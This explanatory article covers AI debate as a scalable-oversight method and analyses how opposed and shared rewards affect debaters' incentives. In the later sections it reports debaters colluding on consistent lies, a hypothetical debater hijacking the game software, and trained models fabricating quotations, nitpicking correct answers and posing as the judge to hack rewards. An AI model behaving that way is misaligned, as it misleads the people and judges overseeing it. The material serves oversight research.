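# AI debate with more than two agents or with non-zero-sum rewards

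## How does debate between two opposed AI systems work?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training reinforces the winning debater's behavior. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, set out the idea. Debate has since become one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems whose work is too large or intricate for people to check directly.

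In standard AI debate, one debater wins exactly what the other loses. A designer could change this setup by having the debaters share a reward, adding more debaters, or using several judges. Working out the effects of such changes requires understanding the standard game and a few tools from game theory.

### The rules

The game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
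3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the faces match and loses a point to the other if they differ. A debate is zero-sum because the two debaters' probabilities of winning always add up to one.

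Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate serves to train the system, which can state its answer without a debate once training is over.

Under rule 2, both debaters can give the same true answer and compete over who supports it best, whereas in a courtroom or a school debating contest somebody has to defend the weaker side. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage, partly because nobody is explicitly training a system to deceive. Experimenters often drop the rule and assign one debater a false answer, which makes it easy to measure how often the honest debater wins.

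### One path through a tree of arguments

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater gives up because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

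A complete case for one destination would be enormous. Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, Hawaii is warm and needs no passport for an American, and each of these points invites objections and replies. Together they form a tree, and the debate follows one branch. That branch can stand in for the rest because each debater picked its strongest available move at every turn. If there had been a more damaging objection to Alaska than pointing to Bali, a strong debater in Bob's place would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice cannot judge an opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

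The drawback is that debaters can't change their answers. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", Alice should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. People arguing in good faith often switch positions, so the rule makes sense only for debaters whose training has already led them to their best arguments.

### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to choose heads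 or tails with equal probability.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small test with handwritten digits. An image classifier was trained to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, chosen at random, and was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% with random pixels to 85.2% with debate. In these debates the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

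This is modest support, because the liar could mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to show but could not make up false ones. The debaters also chose their moves by search, with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not show whether training would lead to such play.

### What opposed payoffs guarantee

Two-player zero-sum games are unusually simple to analyse. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's payoff when that player uses strategy *x* and the opponent uses *y*; the opponent gets −*u*(*x*, *y*). By choosing the strategy with the best worst case, the first player can guarantee the maximum over *x* of the minimum over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*). The opponent can hold the first player to the minimum over *y* of the maximum over *x*. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that these two numbers are equal in every such game with finitely many moves, provided the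 players may randomise. The common number is called the value of the game. In matching pennies, the two numbers are −1 and 1 without randomising, since a predictable player loses, and both are 0 when the players toss fair coins.

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the first player the same payoff. *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) gives the full proof. Take any equilibrium (*x*\*, *y*\*), and let *u* be the first player's payoff function. Because *y*\* is the opponent's best reply to *x*\*, playing *x*\* guarantees the first player at least *u*(*x*\*, *y*\*). Any other strategy earns at most *u*(*x*\*, *y*\*) against *y*\*, so none can guarantee more. Every equilibrium therefore gives the first player the most that player can guarantee, which is a single number. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that if (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are equilibria,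 so are (*x*, *y*′) and (*x*′, *y*).

Opposed debaters don't need to coordinate on an equilibrium and have nothing to gain jointly by agreeing on one over another, which is part of the case for opposing them. Players in a game that is not zero-sum can face a coordination problem. The lecture notes *The Minimax Theorem* give the example of a couple choosing between football and the theatre. If they go to football together, one gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets 1, and the theatre reverses the payoffs. Going together to either place is an equilibrium, but if each plays their part of a different equilibrium, they end up apart and get nothing.

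In theory, the game can also be solved efficiently. The first player chooses a probability for each move to maximize *v*, the lowest average payoff it can get against any move of the opponent. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of moves, as Nisarg Shah notes in his lecture slides. In a natural-language debate, the moves are all the things a debater might say, so nobody can write the program down, and the debaters have to be trained instead.

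*Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that two-person zero-sum games are among the few areas of game theory with "a fairly sharp, unique prediction". It also shows that adding a third player can eliminate both the unique value and interchangeability, even when the payoffs still add up to zero.

Rewarding debaters for winning does not by itself ensure true answers. In a debate that treats both sides alike, each debater wins half the time in every equilibrium, so an equilibrium in which both repeated the same falsehood would give them the same expected reward as an honest one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, therefore define a debate as truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to an accurate answer. In their simplest model, each debater reveals one feature of the world per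 round. A debate of *N* rounds is truth-promoting whenever the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. This guarantee does not hold when there are fewer rounds than relevant features.

### How much can a weak judge decide?

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one AI system can offer *H* a solution to check, *H* can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Letting an opponent object extends the range of problems further, as does letting the first system reply, and so on with each turn. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate decides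 every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof is nearly immediate. For any problem in PSPACE there is a suitable *H* such that the answer to question *q* is yes exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Alice has a winning strategy exactly when she can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on, until *H* accepts.

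Counting primes illustrates the mechanism. Alice states how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰ and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks a part with a wrong count, and after about a hundred halvings they are disputing a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract some counts and test that number for primality, whereas checking every number below 2¹⁰⁰ would be infeasible.

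Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to inspect only on the order of log *n* bits of the debate, where *n* is the length of the input. Alice writes out the judge's own computation step by step, Bob picks one step he says is false, and the judge checks only that step.

Irving and colleagues rightly call the PSPACE result an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs. It also assumes that the judge can verify the last point in dispute, which is a demanding assumption outside mathematics. Where the judge cannot verify anything, the debaters' statements become what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who tells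 an employer whether her ability is high or low. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, her words carry no information. There is also always a babbling equilibrium, in which the employer ignores whatever Sally says, so she has no reason to make her words informative, and the employer is therefore right to ignore them.

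Theorists of debate mostly avoid the problem of babbling by modeling the judge as a fixed rule instead of a player who can choose to stop listening, as a human judge could.

### Debaters with limits, and how they learn

The central claim may not hold when the debaters' computing power is limited. A dishonest Alice can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that Bob cannot find the false one, even if he knows there is one. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which appeared in experiments before anyone had a theory of it.

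*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job so that he assigns a probability to each subclaim, and Alice must say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If neither debater can locate a flaw, Bob wins. Honest play then succeeds in a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when one player commits to a strategy first and the others respond as well as they can. The standard example, included in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015), is a firm that announces its output before its rival chooses. Shah points out that the order of commitment makes no difference in an ordinary zero-sum game, because of the minimax theorem. It matters here because Bob's winning strategy comes from playing Alice against herself repeatedly, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed.

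In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtain the stronger result, for the same class of problems, that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie by checking a random paper from her two thirds. If Alice instead claims 50 papers out of 99, one error would overturn the result, and Bob can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive. However, true claims supported only by fragile arguments also lose.

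Lying is harder than refuting a lie for some problems and under some rules, but debaters still have to be trained to play well. The usual method is self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did to learn Go. Self-play keeps the opponents evenly matched, and each gets harder to beat as the other improves. Irving and colleagues worried that it could also go in circles, with both debaters becoming honest and forgetting how to expose lies, until one goes back to lying and wins for a while. In the announcement of OpenAI's paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving conceded that they had no guarantee of optimal play or of correct statements.

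Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to the later theory in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Training may never find a winning strategy for the true answer even if one exists, particularly when the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts alone. Wrong verdicts can also make learning harder. In some problems where the best learner would make *d* mistakes with a judge who never errs, *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*.

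### What a designer can change

The payoff is the most obvious thing to change. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided against it because they could then collude on consistent lies. But Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that opposed debaters cannot learn at all and that cooperating debaters can learn after a constant number of mistakes.

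The number of debaters can also vary. One variant in the 2018 paper uses a new pair for every round, so that no debater has a motive to defend an earlier debater's mistake. Designers can choose what each debater sees. Debaters might speak simultaneously, without seeing each other's current statement, or the judge might question them separately. Alternatively, each could have access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works, which would make an intentional lie easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute.

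A single judge may be biased, so Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several. Self-play makes the debaters copies of one model by default, which keeps them equally strong, but two models with different training could also debate.

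## Why do most proposals make the debaters pure opponents?

Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that training AI systems to be convincing sounds dangerous. They still rejected the softer option of rewarding both debaters whenever both argue honestly, because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to measure it. That reward would make the game non-zero-sum, since the debaters could gain or lose together. But a judge can only reward debaters for seeming honest, and two debaters can seem honest by telling lies that agree with each other.

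Suppose each debater earns 1 if the judge finds both of them honest, and nothing otherwise. Alice gives a false but plausible answer, and Bob backs her up. If Bob exposed her, both would earn nothing. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so lying together is a Nash equilibrium. Telling the truth together is also an equilibrium, but the payoffs don't favor it, and the liars earn more if the false answer sounds better. Under zero-sum scoring, Bob starts with an even chance of winning, and exposing Alice makes his victory nearly certain.

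Kovařík and Carey summed up the incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me." They expected it to appear if both debaters are rewarded when both answers seem good, and also if both are penalized when the debate ends inconclusively. Kovařík explained in July 2020 why the seemingly harmless penalty is a problem.

### The price of an objection

Kovařík starts with a single powerful system that earns 1 if a person likes its answer and 0 otherwise. It will learn to give answers that look good, including answers with flaws the person cannot see. So he adds a second copy, which takes the reward away from the first whenever it shows the person a flaw. This helps because some flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm. The critic could also allege flaws that don't exist, so the first system can reply, and the critic can reply in turn. The person also compares two answers instead of grading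 one, because it is easier to say that chocolate ice cream beats vanilla than to rate vanilla out of ten. The result is very close to AI safety via debate, and it works only if a debater that finds a flaw has an incentive to point it out.

Now suppose Alice has noticed a fatal flaw in Bob's answer that is hard to explain. If she keeps quiet, each of them has a 0.50 chance of winning. If she points it out, there is a one in ten chance that the judge ends up confused. Otherwise, her chance of winning rises to 0.55. If a confused judge declares a draw worth 0.5 to each debater, objecting gives Alice an expected score of 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, so she speaks up. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, her expected score from objecting is only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so she does better to say nothing, and the judge never hears about the flaw.

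With these numbers, if a draw is worth half a win, the risk of confusion never deters Alice from speaking, because a draw gives her the same reward as silence. With the penalty, she stays silent whenever that risk exceeds one in eleven.

The penalty for confusing the judge is meant to discourage stalling. If a draw is worth 0.5, a debater with only a 0.2 chance of winning gains by confusing the judge, but it has no reason to do so if confusion is worth 0. However, a confused judge often can't tell whether the cause was stalling or a good objection to a difficult argument, so the penalty discourages both.

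Designers can deal with stalling while keeping the debaters' payoffs opposed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the prover-estimator protocol to reduce the risk of arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate, and kept the game zero-sum. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater win by admitting ignorance and defending the admission. If the question is who would win a long game of Go, and the debate allows 100 moves, Alice can claim that 100 moves won't settle it. Bob refutes her by winning within 100 moves. The judge has to balance rewarding such admissions against getting answers, because debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance always wins.

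### What a shared reward suppresses

Kovařík's example is a case of a more general rule. Let *p* be a debater's probability of winning, counting a draw as half a win, so that the two debaters' values of *p* add up to one. Let *C* be anything that raises both debaters' pay, such as the probability that the judge reaches a verdict. If each debater earns

*p* + *g* × *C*,

where *g* is the size of the shared reward, then a debater makes an objection only if the gain in *p* exceeds *g* times the fall in *C*.

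In the example, objecting raises Alice's *p* from 0.50 to 0.545 and lowers the probability of a verdict from 1 to 0.9. A rule that both debaters lose when the judge is confused takes half a win from each, so *g* is 0.5. By objecting, Alice would gain 0.045 from the higher *p* and lose 0.05 from the lower chance of a verdict, so she stays silent. She would object if *g* were below 0.45.

The same rule covers any two-player game, because any pair of payoffs can be split into an opposed part (half their difference) and a shared part (half their sum). A small shared part suppresses only objections that barely move the judge. Losing those objections still matters, since an objection may have little effect because the flaw is too subtle for the judge to appreciate, and catching subtle flaws is the reason for having a debate.

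Sharing a reward *C* between the debaters does no harm if exposing a flaw raises *C*. If *C* were the probability that the judge ends up with the right answer, sharing it would add to the incentive to object. The argument against sharing therefore depends on what the designer can measure. In training, the designer sees whether the judge reached a verdict or seemed satisfied, and both can become less likely when a debater raises an awkward truth. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless favors a non-zero-sum score that he thinks can make honesty an equilibrium.

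Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, examined debaters who care a little about whether the person they advise is right. In the simplest version, a question has one true and one false answer, and two debaters who know the truth choose their answers in turn. If their answers differ, each presents evidence for its own over many rounds, and the person then picks a debater. If their answers match, the person picks a debater at random. Evidence for the true answer may be slightly more or less persuasive than evidence for the false one. A debater earns 1 if the person picks it, plus a small amount *ε* if the person is right.

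When *ε* is between −1/4 and 1/4, the small term does not change the result. Both debaters give whichever answer is easier to support, true or false, even when they would slightly prefer the person to believe the other one.

Suppose the truth is harder to support than a false answer, and Alice states the truth. Bob can agree, for an expected payoff of 1/2 + *ε*, where *ε* is the value of their shared interest in the truth, or he can contradict her and win, for a payoff of 1. He agrees only if *ε* is more than 1/2. If it is less, Alice expects him to contradict her, so she gives the false answer herself. A designer could offer a large enough bonus for the truth only by already knowing the right answer.

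### Sharing that changes nothing

Kovařík warned that any departure from fully adversarial rewards would probably force debaters to choose between exposing flaws and protecting their joint reward. This is too broad, because some apparent sharing leaves every incentive as it was. Suppose each debater puts a weight *w* on the other's win and 1 − *w* on its own. If Alice wins with probability *p*, her payoff is

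(1 − *w*)*p* + *w*(1 − *p*) = *w* + (1 − 2*w*)*p*.

As long as *w* is less than one half, Alice's payoff rises with *p*, so she wants what she wanted before. With *w* = 0.3, she earns 0.3 + 0.4*p*. In Kovařík's example, with draws counted as half a win, objecting raises her payoff from 0.50 to 0.518, so she still objects. If *w* is exactly one half, she earns the same whatever happens and has no reason to argue, and if *w* is greater than one half, she would try to lose.

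Training can also proceed much as before. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) shows that two standard families of learning algorithms behave the same way in a rescaled game as in the original zero-sum game, if the learning rates match the new scale. With *w* = 0.3, every difference in reward shrinks to 40%, so the learning rates should be 2.5 times as large.

Rescaling is also the only change that leaves two players pure opponents. Game theorists had relied on this since the 1950s, and Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) proved it in its most general form so far in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*. They call a two-player game adversarial if, whenever one player ranks an outcome at least as high as another, the opponent ranks it no higher, counting gambles between outcomes as outcomes. Every such game can be made zero-sum by multiplying one player's payoffs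 by a positive number, adding a constant, or both. Every other two-player game has two outcomes, possibly gambles, where moving from one to the other benefits one player without hurting the opponent. Kovařík's warning is correct for those games, though the theorem does not show how often debaters would reach such outcomes, or whether reaching them would mean hiding a flaw.

A designer can accidentally give the debaters a shared interest through the reward for a draw. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and a draw earns each debater *d*, where *d* is between 0 and 1. The debaters rank the three outcomes in opposite orders for any such *d*, but they are pure opponents only when *d* is 0.5. If *d* is 0.3, both would rather toss a coin for the win, which is worth 0.5 on average, than accept a draw. If *d* is 0.7, both would rather draw than toss the coin, and they might learn to leave the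 judge undecided.

Another change that looks harmless is to add a bonus that depends only on the opponent's action. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) shows that such bonuses do not change a game's equilibria, because no player can affect its own bonus. But they can still allow both players to gain by cooperating. For example, suppose each debater decides at the start whether to attack or hold back, and an attack shifts 0.05 of win probability from the opponent to the attacker. Each debater also earns 0.08 if the opponent holds back.

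| | Bob attacks | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice attacks** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.63, 0.45 |
| **Alice holds back** | 0.45, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.58 |

The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff. Attacking gives a debater a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, with or without the bonus, so the only equilibrium is for both to attack. But both would score higher if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and players who meet repeatedly can sometimes maintain a truce that would fail if they met only once.

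The bonus is also hard to implement when the debaters take turns. Bob's later statements depend on Alice's earlier ones, so Alice can influence any bonus that depends on what Bob actually says.

Debaters in a zero-sum debate cannot both gain by cooperating unless the payoff comes from outside the game. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters could use their memory of past debates to make better decisions in later ones, but that optimal play in a zero-sum game would still treat each debate separately.

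### When the payoffs are opposed only on paper

The designer's scoring rule determines what the debaters gain only if they can't gain anything outside the debate. Irving and colleagues considered that one debater, Alice, might find a security flaw in the debate software and rewrite the game so that both debaters win forever. They hoped that her opponent, Bob, would report her and win the debate. But Bob would also benefit from the attack, so he has a reason to report it only if he still values a single victory more. *The “AI Debate” Debate* describes a proposed precaution, which is to put the moderator in a sealed room and end the debate when the moderator leaves. The result is then final before anyone can act on what the debaters said, so they have nothing to gain by influencing events outside the room.

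Opposed payoffs also don't produce opposed behavior if the debaters hold different beliefs. In Kovařík's example, one of two enemies thinks a sweet is chocolate and the other thinks it is poison, so both want the first to eat it. Likewise, two debaters may both welcome a confusing argument if each expects to benefit from it, although at most one can be right. Kovařík assumed that the debaters would be copies of one model, which would remove most such disagreements, but copies may also find it easier to collude.

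### What opposition costs

Irving and colleagues expected a losing debater to take risks, as a Go player who is behind often does by starting a large, complicated fight. The fight worsens the player's expected final score but raises the chance of winning, which is all that counts. A losing debater will sometimes look for a subtle argument that might turn out to be important, which is useful, but it may also lie or confuse matters in the hope that something works.

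Suppose the judge could score the debate from −1, a total defeat for Alice, to 1, a total victory. If she argues soberly, she will score −0.2. If she adds a tangled argument, she has a 30% chance of scoring 0.3 and a 70% chance of scoring −0.7. Her average score falls from −0.2 to −0.4, but her chance of winning rises from zero to 30%. If her reward depends only on who wins, she will make the tangled argument.

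The 2018 paper's remedy is to use the debaters' scores as their rewards. If Alice receives a score of *a*, Bob receives −*a*, so the game remains zero-sum, and she now loses 0.2 on average by gambling. However, the judge must say how good each case was as well as which was better. The problem comes from the win-or-lose verdict, so solving it doesn't require giving the debaters a common interest.

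Kovařík and Carey give one formula for such a score. Each debater's answer and the judge's final belief are numbers between 0 and 1. Alice earns the distance between Bob's answer and the judge's belief, minus the distance between her own answer and that belief. If she said 0.7, Bob said 0.4 and the judge ends at 0.6, she earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and Bob loses 0.1. A debater therefore scores higher by answering closer to the judge's belief, even if the opponent's answer is closer still. But the score measures closeness only to the judge's belief, so it gives no protection if the judge is confidently wrong.

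Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used fractional rewards for a different reason. They asked an AI judge for eight independent votes and rewarded each debater with its share, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two shares always add up to one, so the debaters are still pure opponents. Averaging reduces noise, but a debater's expected share equals its probability of winning a single vote. A gamble that raises this probability therefore still raises the debater's expected reward, even if it makes the argument worse.

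A more serious objection is that opposition trains AI systems to lie. If a designer assigns one debater a false answer, training rewards that debater for deceiving the judge whenever it wins. Kenton's team note that earlier training experiments assigned debaters the wrong side half the time. Irving and colleagues had already argued that nobody in their game has to lie, since both debaters can give the same true answer. They also suggested instructing judges to punish any misleading statement that the opponent exposes.

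Their reply depends on debaters being free to choose their answers, but Kenton's team removed that choice for one debater. In their experiments, Alice wrote a solution to a competition-style math problem, Bob criticized it, and a weaker judge decided whether her final answer was correct. Both debaters were Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash, or a closely related model, and were trained on the verdicts, while the judge stayed fixed. Bob's reward rose as the judge's confidence in Alice's answer fell, so when her answer was correct, he could increase his reward only by misleading the judge.

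The researchers instructed Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he nitpicked as much as when he was instructed to attack. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. When they set no word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. The payoffs also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly.

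Although Bob was an imperfect opponent, training against him did more good than harm. Without him, Alice learned to insert remarks posing as the judge or a critic, and these appeared in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with 77.3% when an automatic checker rewarded her for correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training Alice alone, and sometimes did worse.

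A critic who can agree with a solution does not have to attack correct ones. In one such format, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and both can win or both can lose. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Adding the critic improved the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale for three of five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. Much of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

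Elasky and colleagues did not train the critic on the judge's verdicts, so it had nothing to gain by agreeing with a wrong solution. If a designer did train the critic, and rewarded it whenever the judge's verdict matched its own, a critic that endorsed a false but convincing solution would be rewarded along with the proposer. Pointing out the error would be rewarded only if the judge understood it. Collaborative debate, in which the debaters are instructed to find the truth together, has the same problem if training rewards them for the judge's approval. Bob was instructed to be an honest broker, but he did not act as one when his reward favored doing otherwise.

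## How much conflict of interest does a judge need between advisers?

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a decision maker can learn from informed advisers who have their own interests. The decision maker has the same job as a debate judge, but is a player who knows what the advisers want and discounts their claims accordingly, unlike the fixed judge in most debate theory.

How much conflict of interest a judge needs depends heavily on what the advisers can prove. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into models where advisers can withhold information but cannot lie, and models of cheap talk, where they can say anything without penalty. An AI debate usually falls between the two, because the judge can check some statements but has to take others on trust.

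### One adviser who can prove nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In its simplest version, the right action is a number *θ*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Alice knows *θ* and the judge does not. The judge loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and *θ*. Alice loses the square of the distance between the action and *θ* + 0.1, so she always wants the judge to choose an action 0.1 too high.

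If the judge took Alice's number at face value, she would add 0.1 to it. If the judge subtracted 0.1, she would add 0.2, and so on, so the judge can't rely on any exact figure. A vague statement can still be credible. Suppose Alice says only whether *θ* is below or above some cutoff *x*, and the judge chooses the middle of the range she names, which is *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. Right at the cutoff, Alice must be indifferent between the two statements, so her favorite action has to lie halfway between the judge's two responses:

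*x* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*x*)/4, which gives *x* = 0.3.

The judge therefore chooses 0.15 or 0.65. If *θ* is 0.29, Alice wants the judge to choose 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she admits that the number is low.

Alice can't credibly say anything more precise. In this model, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, and three such ranges would not fit between 0 and 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three ranges and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, she can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, equilibria divide the possible values into ranges. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies and fixes mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist.

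Babbling, in which the judge ignores Alice, is also an equilibrium. Theorists usually set it aside because, before Alice learns *θ*, both players expect to do better in the two-range equilibrium. The judge's average loss is 0.031 there, compared with 0.083 under babbling. With a single adviser whose bias is this small, the judge would do even better by letting her decide, since the loss would then be at most 0.01.

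### A second adviser who leans the other way

Suppose Bob speaks after hearing Alice. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, proved that the judge always gains by consulting both advisers if they lean in opposite directions, but never gains if they lean in the same direction. For example, if the right number is 0.5 and both advisers want 0.6, Bob has no reason to object when Alice says 0.6.

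Suppose instead that Bob wants the judge to choose a number 0.1 too low. The judge can then have Alice name a number and let Bob either accept it or name one at least 0.2 lower. If Bob names a number, the judge uses it, and otherwise the judge uses Alice's.

The gap of 0.2 makes Bob's objections believable. If the truth is 0.5 and Alice reports it truthfully, Bob would like 0.4, but the nearest number he can name is 0.3, which suits him no better than 0.5, so he accepts her report. If Alice says 0.55, Bob can get 0.35, which he prefers, and Alice ends up much further from the 0.6 she wanted than if she had told the truth. If she says 0.8, he names 0.4, and she is again worse off than if she had told the truth.

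The rule fails at the bottom of the scale because when Alice names a number below 0.2, Bob cannot name one 0.2 lower. The judge can then conclude only that the truth is below 0.2, and chooses 0.1. Everywhere else the judge learns the exact truth, and the average loss falls from 0.031 to 0.0007. Krishna and Morgan proved that when each expert speaks once, in turn, no equilibrium reveals the truth in every case.

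They also found that a right of rebuttal can lead to full disclosure. In the example, suppose Alice may pass instead of naming a number. Bob then names one, and Alice may replace it with a number at least 0.2 higher. When the truth is near 0, Alice has plenty of room to replace Bob's number with a higher one, so Bob gains nothing by understating, and Alice does better by passing than by exaggerating. When the truth is near 1, Alice names the number herself, and Bob has room to object.

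This result supports zero-sum debate less than it seems to, because Alice and Bob are not pure opponents. If *e* is the judge's error, Alice's payoff is −(*e* − 0.1)² and Bob's is −(*e* + 0.1)². These add up to −2*e*² − 0.02, which is highest when the judge is exactly right. So Alice and Bob share an interest in the judge's accuracy, which is the harmless kind of shared reward, and the result depends on it. Bob's objection is believable only because he would not want the judge's estimate to be much more than 0.1 too low. If he always wanted the lowest possible number, he would object to everything, and the judge would learn nothing from his objections.

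In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a decision maker who delegates a choice to experts, instead of only listening to them, prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. A second expert can help even if he is as biased as the first, or more so. The decision maker can also gain by committing in advance to an element of surprise. Krishna and Morgan's decision maker makes no such commitments, but someone who trains an AI judge or writes its rules can make them. The case for opposite biases may therefore be weaker in AI debate than in their model.

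### Questions with several dimensions

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the judge chooses only one number. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when the unknown has several dimensions and the judge has more than one adviser, full disclosure is possible for almost any combination of biases, however large.

Suppose the judge must set separate budgets for schools and roads. Alice wants far too much spent on schools but agrees with the judge about roads. Bob wants far too much spent on roads but agrees about schools. The judge asks Alice only about roads and Bob only about schools. Nothing Alice says can change the school budget, so she has no reason to lie about roads. Advisers can also be useful when they are biased about both budgets. For example, an adviser who wants to overspend equally on both can still be trusted on how to divide a fixed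 total.

The method works only if the judge can trust the two advisers about different things. If Alice wants $10 million too much for each budget and Bob wants $10 million too little for each, the judge can trust both about how to divide the money but neither about the total, which remains a one-dimensional question. Exactly opposite biases and identical biases are therefore among the rare cases in which the method fails.

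Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) revisited the question for more general sets of possible answers, because the method can also fail when those answers are restricted. If the two budgets together cannot exceed a fixed sum, Alice's figure for roads and Bob's figure for schools may add up to more than that. The judge then has to choose something else, and an adviser might lie to force that outcome.

### Advisers who can prove what they say

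When advisers can show evidence but can't fake it, even one biased adviser may be enough. Suppose Alice ran ten tests on a program and wants the judge to believe that it passed as many as possible. She can choose which results to show. A skeptical judge assumes that every result she withholds is a failure, so she shows every pass, and the judge learns how many tests the program passed.

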